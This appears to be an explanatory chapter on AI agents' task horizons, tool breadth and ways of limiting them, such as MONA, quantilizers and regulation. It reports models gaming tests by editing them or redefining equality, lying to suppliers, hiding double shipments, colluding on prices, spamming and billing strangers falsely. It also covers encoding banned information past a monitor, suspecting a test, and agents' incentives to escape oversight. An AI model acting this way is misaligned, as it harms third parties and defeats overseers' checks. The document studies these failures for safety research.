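Using minutes of human time as a scale assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the shape of the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increased, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

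Progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did. The corrections mainly affect models from around the time of GPT-4, and the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

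They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability even where its times in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume the straight line continues beyond the current tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Tasks that take several weeks could be barely harder than those that take several days, or far harder. For 29% of the current tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a valid measurement.

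The human timings are also less certain than the standard method assumes. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours and two others give up after 6. The standard method records 2 hours, although a typical person would need more. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

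The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense, because if every task takes people twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

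The discrepancy between benchmarks and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For the best models in early September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

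Differences in measurement may explain some of this gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. Company staff also know their own code, and METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that this alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, if the companies count their employees' time. Some of the requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But closing a 33-fold gap would take several such corrections together. It seems safest to treat METR's horizons as a measure of what agents can do with well-specified, checkable work, and to expect much less from agents working on somebody else's unfinished project.

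### Passing tests without solving the task

A high score on checkable work also means less if it comes from reward hacking. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the tests. METR therefore has language models, keyword searches and staff check for suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it settles the scores. Its January revision also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to hack.

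Finding hacks this way is slow, and reviewers can miss some. In 2025 Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced ImpossibleBench, which avoids the problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a test requires a slightly wrong result, such as 2 + 3 equaling 6 for a function that is supposed to add two numbers. In another, two tests require different results for the same input. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so the share of tasks an agent passes measures how often it cheats.

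GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected a slightly wrong result. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tests' inputs, or redefined equality so that the comparison would succeed. Stronger models generally cheated more. Such a run can score very high on optimization power if the system ranks passing the tests highest, since a program written without regard to the tests would almost never pass.

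A high cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't show that a model cheats as often on ordinary ones, where honest work can succeed. The model may also have treated the tests as a correction to the instructions, much as the chess-playing models may have misread what they were allowed to do. But editing a test or redefining equality is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. In the CheatBench games, differences between models were still large in 2026.

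Zhong and colleagues also tried changing what the agents could do. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also removed feedback that honest agents use. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Adding an action that let agents stop and report a problem to a person helped in some cases. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%.

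## General assistants with tools: long tasks and open-ended actions

A coding agent that can report a problem to a person has one action that affects something beyond its files and tests. If the same model also has email, a web browser and a payment card, it becomes a general assistant, like the ones that ran the office shop and Luna's store.

The language model itself only continues a text. Software around it turns the text into actions:

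1. The software puts together a text from the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes and the latest events.
2. The model writes what comes next. This may include a request to use a tool, such as an order for 40 cans of cola.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, for example the supplier's reply.
4. The model reads the longer text and continues. The loop ends when the model declares the job finished, when it reaches a limit on steps or cost, or when a person stops it.

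A general assistant's tools and the accounts they can log into determine the range of actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive files with a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or the ability to run code with the right access keys. Removing the Drive tool therefore changes very little if the assistant still has a logged-in browser.

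An assistant's horizon depends partly on its instructions and partly on its memory. If the instructions are to "make as much money as you can this year", a sale in November counts as much as one in March. But the assistant can pursue that goal only if it has access in November to what it agreed to in March. Its network doesn't change while it works, so any information about earlier events has to be in the text it is processing, and it can process only a limited amount at once. When a job outgrows this limit, the software drops or summarizes old text, and the assistant depends on its notes.

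How much an assistant does without asking the user also depends on its settings. Stein contrasts voice assistants such as Siri, which ask the user about most steps, with Claude Code, a coding agent that can take many steps after a single request.

### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

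- Autonomy is how much the agent can do without direction from a person.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them.
- Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

An agent that can only observe scores 0 for efficacy. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. Intermediate powers add one point to these scores, and comprehensive powers add two.

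| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Breadth corresponds to efficacy more than to generality. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything, but it changed little unless somebody acted on its answers. Claude with tools is equally general but has higher efficacy, because it can operate other software itself. Horizon is closest to goal complexity, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length as one rough measure of that complexity. They expect memory to raise it, because memory lets an agent carry out a plan over time.

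The two language models also differ in reasoning ability, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The efficacy scores are also debatable. An agent with intermediate powers that works through people gets a 3, the same as a robot vacuum cleaner with limited powers over physical objects. Luna hired staff and commissioned a mural by sending messages, which suggests that the scale underrates assistants that can pay people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their levels as rough guides that need more precise measurement.

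### What the tools can do

Stein's study shows which actions developers are making available to AI agents. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A program called an MCP server offers an agent one or more tools. Stein collected public servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and used a language model to remove false matches. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, from November 2024 to February 2026.

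The language model then sorted the tools by what they do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. It also sorted them by where they work. A narrow-purpose tool might only send cryptocurrency, while a general-purpose tool might click anywhere on a computer screen. Human experts who checked samples agreed with 81% of the model's labels for what tools do and 72% of its labels for where they work.

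To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download counts from two large software registries. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. The two trends are connected, since 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools, such as ones that control a browser. Among the published tools in the collection, perception tools, which read information, still outnumber action tools, 51% to 36%.

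The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Agents are helping to build these tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62% over the same period. The number of servers that can make payments increased from 47 to 1,578.

Most agents still seem to work on software. Tools for software and other IT work account for 67% of the collection, and servers that mainly offer such tools receive 90% of the downloads. Stein found public tools for filing taxes, navigating drones and managing medication, but few others with such high stakes. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorize prescriptions.

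Download counts are a weak measure of use because they record installations and don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 2 tools for reading and 18 for acting, installing it adds 18 action uses, even if the agent only reads. The counts also miss tools that run on remote servers, copies that companies keep internally, and the ready-made connections in products such as claude.ai. They overrepresent developers too. IT tools had a share of 90% by downloads, but about 80% on Smithery, which records uses.

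The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact percentages. Action tools' share of downloads rose even faster among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects can't explain the increase. But lists of tools become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or to pay bills.

### Do they steer the same way each time?

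An assistant with many tools is a strong optimizer only if its actions keep pushing toward the same outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a bias, while one whose results differ from run to run has variance. They split the total into these two parts:

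error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

On multiple-choice questions, a model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. Another gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both have an average error of 1.20, but the first model's error is all bias. The second model's probabilities balance out at 0.5, so 0.69 of its error is bias and the remaining 0.51 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that is variance, is therefore 42%.

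Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, AI safety questions, and software issues from SWE-bench. In all of these areas, errors were less coherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer tasks are also harder, so the researchers compared the shorter half of the attempts at each task with the longer half. The longer attempts were clearly less coherent, although they succeeded about as often. This is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that length causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer because it is already uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

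Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this result was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to head for that point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

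Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to their number. This helps with exam questions, but an assistant can't repeat an action like sending an email and average the results, so it has to notice and correct errors as it goes. Letting models reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that their measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion, because a model with tiny errors can still count as highly incoherent.

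The measure for software tasks shows how serious this objection is. Suppose a model's program is graded pass or fail on a single test, and it passes with probability p.

- The average error is 1 − p.
- The bias part is (1 − p)².
- The variance is p(1 − p).
- Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

On this measure, a model that passes 99% of the time is 99% incoherent, while a model that always fails is perfectly coherent. The measure describes the pattern of a model's errors, not how strongly the model steers toward success.

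The critic adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies its objective. He also rejected the charge that the paper ignores deceptive systems, arguing that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which is bias.

This second reply works only if the test gives the system a reason to reveal its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may still behave well because that is useful to it. Such a system would make few errors of either kind on a science exam.

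The tasks also had clear and correct objectives. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias will dominate as models improve when training rewards the wrong thing. GPT-5's frequent cheating on impossible programming tasks looks more like this kind of failure.

An incoherent system can still be effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes an earlier version of the theory, which treats effective capability as total capability multiplied by the share that a system applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times another's capability and half its coherence would be five times as effective.

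### Ability that goes unused

An assistant can also fall short by not using abilities it has. Besides the tower task described earlier, Everitt and colleagues gave language models several harder ones. In one, the model had to decide how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the updates contained passages from Wikipedia. A combined task also required the model to measure the blocks first.

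Models often failed to use abilities they had. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the plan. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but still took only one measurement of each, so taking too few measurements wasn't always an oversight. Models also estimated heights less well in larger tasks, and the growing length of the text didn't explain this.

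The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait. But the researchers tested only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also train models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals well. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions.

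### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can keep pursuing one goal for a long time. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest and some deliveries are late. The agent's score is the money in its account at the end. According to Epoch AI, a run involves many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent needs good notes.

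The highest averages in September 2026 came from OpenAI's models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

All five models kept a business running for the whole simulated year, but they earned far less than was possible. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the top score. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each average comes from only five or six runs and the margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100.

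The models made some of this money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid that suppliers had shipped orders twice, and made hiding it a written policy. Memory can therefore make both good work and misconduct more consistent.

Andon Labs also runs competitions in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. In an earlier contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three newer models from September didn't collude.

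Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth in November. It suspected throughout the year that it was taking a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), and recalled details of the research paper about the test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. But its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained poorly.

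This makes the results harder to interpret. A model that recognizes a simulation may be less honest than it would be with real suppliers, or too cautious to show what it can do.

### Real money

Tests with real money avoid part of this problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unrestricted computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue and had spent about $360 on purchases. Running the models had cost another $2,800.

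Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Others took harmful actions. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately.

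A later test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, and they could create other agents to help them. They weren't allowed to contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver products within 24 hours.

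*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Among the other businesses, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503.

Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so this is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year. The short test also favors caution, because advertising and product development cost money now and pay off later, if at all. An agent judged after 77 hours does well to spend almost nothing. Even so, the contrast with the simulation is large, where the machine comes with customers that a real business would have to find.

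### Work at a research institute

Business results depend on luck and on other people's decisions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

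In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

The models had trouble with research judgment. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which limits how much they can improve their work by checking it themselves. Epoch is one employer, with high standards and an unusual mix of tasks, but its test covers work that automatic scoring leaves out.

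### On paper and in practice

An assistant with a browser, an email account and a payment card can in principle do nearly anything a person can do at a desk, but most agents seem to work on software, and developers often restrict them. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of the organizations deploying agents limited how long they could act alone, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* and found that the developers often contained risks by limiting the autonomy and goal complexity that made their agents useful. These limits are choices and settings, so an owner can remove them quickly.

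The horizon is harder to extend. By METR's measure, agents can finish a week's worth of well-specified software work, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that agents' abilities are getting harder to measure. Agents can keep a simulated shop open for a year, but following a goal for that long requires more than staying active. Fable 5.2 missed out on wholesale prices by ordering little at a time, and several of the agents with real money were idle for most of their time.

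For now, the range of actions these assistants can take has advanced further than their ability to carry out long tasks. This makes them more capable of causing harm than of building a business. With a payment account, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for thousands of dollars in less than three days, while none of the agents with real money found a way to make a profit.

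## What happens when horizon or breadth is limited

A developer who doesn't want an agent to bill strangers can take away its payment account, check on it more often, or train it to optimize only for its next step. Each limit also tests how the agent was using what the developer restricted. If a shorter horizon ends the cheating and leaves the useful work intact, the long horizon was mostly helping the agent cheat.

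### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran this experiment at Google DeepMind. They were worried about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several actions that would not earn it separately. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action to maximize

reward = immediate result + an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later

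Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action for the total reward of the whole task. MONA in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0 and instead rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, judged without seeing what it leads to. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. If the task is to recognize isosceles triangles, for example, the model could write ten tests whose right answer is always "true" and then a program that always answers "true".

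Correct tests earned up to 0.1 and the program up to 1. Suppose the program would earn 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 0.7 and 1.1, so it favors trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.1 at the step where the model writes them, so training doesn't favor either. In the experiment, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse programs, as a separate set of good tests showed. (Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.)

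In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, but warned about the tiny surplus when an otherwise identical applicant was English. The monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its results.

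The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the honest solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.70.

This test isolates the horizon best because the researchers could lengthen it gradually while keeping the available actions the same. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but some horizons were still long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

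In a fourth environment, unlike the first three, agents ended up behaving the same way under ordinary training as under MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but settled on competing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup. Whatever the cause, a long horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a profitable long-term scheme.

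### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

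How much performance an agent loses from a short horizon depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects the true value of the best possible plan, MONA finds that plan. If approval instead reflects the value of continuing as an expert would, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. A longer horizon doesn't always improve results. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because a tempting second step leads to a bad ending.

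The protection is also easy to undo by accident. In the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a measure of how well a fixed copy of the model performed with the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality again, because its approval now depended on the outcome of later steps. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming test, for example, the model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers.

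In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. He first checked the original contrast using the DeepMind team's released data, then ran small experiments of his own.

| Training | Hacked the task | Solved it as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

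The agent in the last row mostly failed at the task, so the result doesn't show that learned overseers are safe. An agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to push in two. It may have needed more training, since it had only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The first two rows come from the original data, so they aren't an independent replication.

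### Choosing less aggressively

Another approach is to keep the horizon and weaken the selection. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best few percent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the problem using the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

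A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be if, for example, a person were choosing. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those in proportion to its original probability. This limits the expected harm:

- Let p(a) be the base probability of action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it picks each of them with probability p(a)/q. It never picks the others.
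- Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, where h(a) is never negative.
- The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of its probabilities times h(a). This is at most the sum of p(a) × h(a)/q, or 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the trading plans people would come up with causes a crash that costs others $100 million. Choosing a plan the way people do then has an expected harm of $10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, so its expected harm is at most $1 million. If crashing the market also makes the most money, a maximizer always picks such a plan.

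Measured against the base distribution, any action in the top 1% represents at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimization. Each further bit halves q and doubles the limit on harm. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average score if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

A long horizon weakens the limit that quantilizing places on expected harm. If a system quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 50%, a particular ten-step sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the original distribution, so the limit is 1,024 times the original expected harm instead of twice. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 2 but requires a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

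*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such distributions are hard to find and warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 could crash the market every time. A quantilizer that builds another agent also has no particular reason to make that agent a quantilizer.

Training a model to imitate people doesn't fully solve the problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies systems that must stay close to an imitation of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, it is uncertain what the person would do, so a good imitator assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. A system can then choose those actions while staying close to the imitation. Quantilizers that use learned distributions seem to have the same weakness.

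Picking the best of n answers also limits harm, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this encourages reward hacking when scores are reliable only for typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual ones. A gentler version picks higher-scoring candidates more often without always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. In one condition, robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, 48.7% when they always took the top candidate, and 53.0% with the gentler rule. Most of the gain disappeared when selection was very weak.

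### Narrow services and restricted tools

Limiting breadth can have little effect on how well a system does its job. Leela and AlphaZero play superhuman chess with no actions outside the game, and a program that manages a data center's workload doesn't need email or a bank account. Farquhar and colleagues describe how such a program could work freely within a safe set of allowed actions. Suppose it has three dials with ten settings each, and every combination has a different effect. Forbidding half of the 1,000 combinations then reduces its empowerment by only 1 bit. That small loss is well worth accepting if the forbidden half contains all the combinations that could damage equipment.

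It's much harder to draw such an envelope around an assistant that uses a computer, because there are usually many ways to get the same result. If the developer forbids it to delete files permanently, it may still be able to overwrite them. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. When a designer blocks one route to a goal, the next best route is often a very similar one that is still open. The report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a similar example, in which a system that is forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people with true ones.

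A system that can only answer questions may be less safe than it seems, because people may ask it for plans and then carry them out. Its breadth then includes whatever those people can do. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has a design that addresses this by also limiting the horizon. He explained in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that the agent works with one person in a sealed room, and the door opens only after the agent's task has ended. The agent may understand how its advice would change the world, but nothing that happens after the door opens can affect its reward. Cohen acknowledges that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that requires frequent contact with the economy.

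People also loosen simpler restrictions for convenience. *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* observes that bans on letting AI act on its own keep turning into permission "with mitigations", which users can then switch off. It quotes the settings that let a user skip all approval prompts and remove the sandbox.

### Rules about planning and autonomy

If owners can remove limits so easily, governments might have to require them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It defines these as systems designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a goal over a long horizon. The paper, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build such systems.

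Their argument starts with an agent that maximizes reward. If people might withhold the reward, the agent has an incentive to stop them from interfering, much as staying on is optimal for most goals in the power-seeking theorem. A safety test can't easily rule this out, because a capable agent given a real chance to escape might take it, and one that recognizes a fake chance will behave well until after its release. Cohen said in the interview that tricking agents could work for years and then fail with the first one that sees through the trick.

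The proposal covers only planners with dangerous capabilities, which excludes harmless ones such as chess programs. Regulators would therefore need a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the resources it takes to produce them. Cohen suggested using the amount of training computation as a crude stand-in. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because their actions should be no more effective than a person's. He accepts that the rule would also stop some safe systems, and would relax it once researchers can tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

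The exemption is narrower than it may seem, because language models are becoming more like the agents Cohen wants to ban. In 2024 he considered them weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their strength to imitating text, but developers have since relied more on rewarding success at long tasks. Researchers also disagree about what a ban would prevent. If Barak and Edelman are right that the future is too unpredictable for elaborate plans, long-term planners are less dangerous than the proposal assumes, but also less useful, so a ban would sacrifice less.

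Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. The paper argues that training computation is the wrong thing to measure because an agent can gain much of its ability by searching and reasoning after training, and can store the results for later use or share the work with other agents. Under the proposal, a developer would give the regulator a list of the agent's possible actions, a maximum number of consecutive actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If all sequences of T − 1 actions have proved very safe, the regulator could allow sequences of T actions.

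This rule has the advantage that anyone can count actions without having to observe the whole state of the world, which is impossible. It would also slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends. But the required evidence is hard to get. With 20 possible actions, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten, so developers could test only a tiny sample. Testing short sequences may also reveal little about whether longer ones are safe. In Camera Dropbox, a sequence can be harmful only if it is long enough to block the camera and push in both boxes.

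What counts as one action matters too, because an agent might write a program in a single action, and that program might then send a thousand emails. Osogami would require every action on the list to be safe by itself, and says that an agent isn't ready for release if its actions are too open-ended to check. That seems to exclude most agents with a command line. He leaves open which actions to count, how to make agents stop reliably, and what to do about agents that work toward the same result without coordinating.

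Limiting the number of actions an agent can take does not limit its horizon. An agent allowed only ten actions can still choose them for their effects ten years later.

### Can useful systems do without long-term aims?

Arbital argues that consequence-based choice is hard to remove because it is close to what makes AI useful. Even a system that only imitates a person has to represent that person's planning somehow, or it will imitate planning badly.

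*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes the stronger claim that a system doing new science on the scale of curing cancer must choose its actions based on their consequences. We can describe the result we want from such a project, but not the steps. Researchers will run into obstacles that nobody predicted, so nobody can prepare a response to each one. A system that keeps overcoming these obstacles must therefore be working out which actions lead to the result.

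This seems right, but it leaves open how broad the choice has to be. A chess program also chooses moves for their consequences, but only their consequences on the board. Perhaps a research system could likewise optimize within research, without optimizing for anything outside it. AlphaEvolve came close to this when it found a better way to multiply matrices, since it only proposed programs and received scores.

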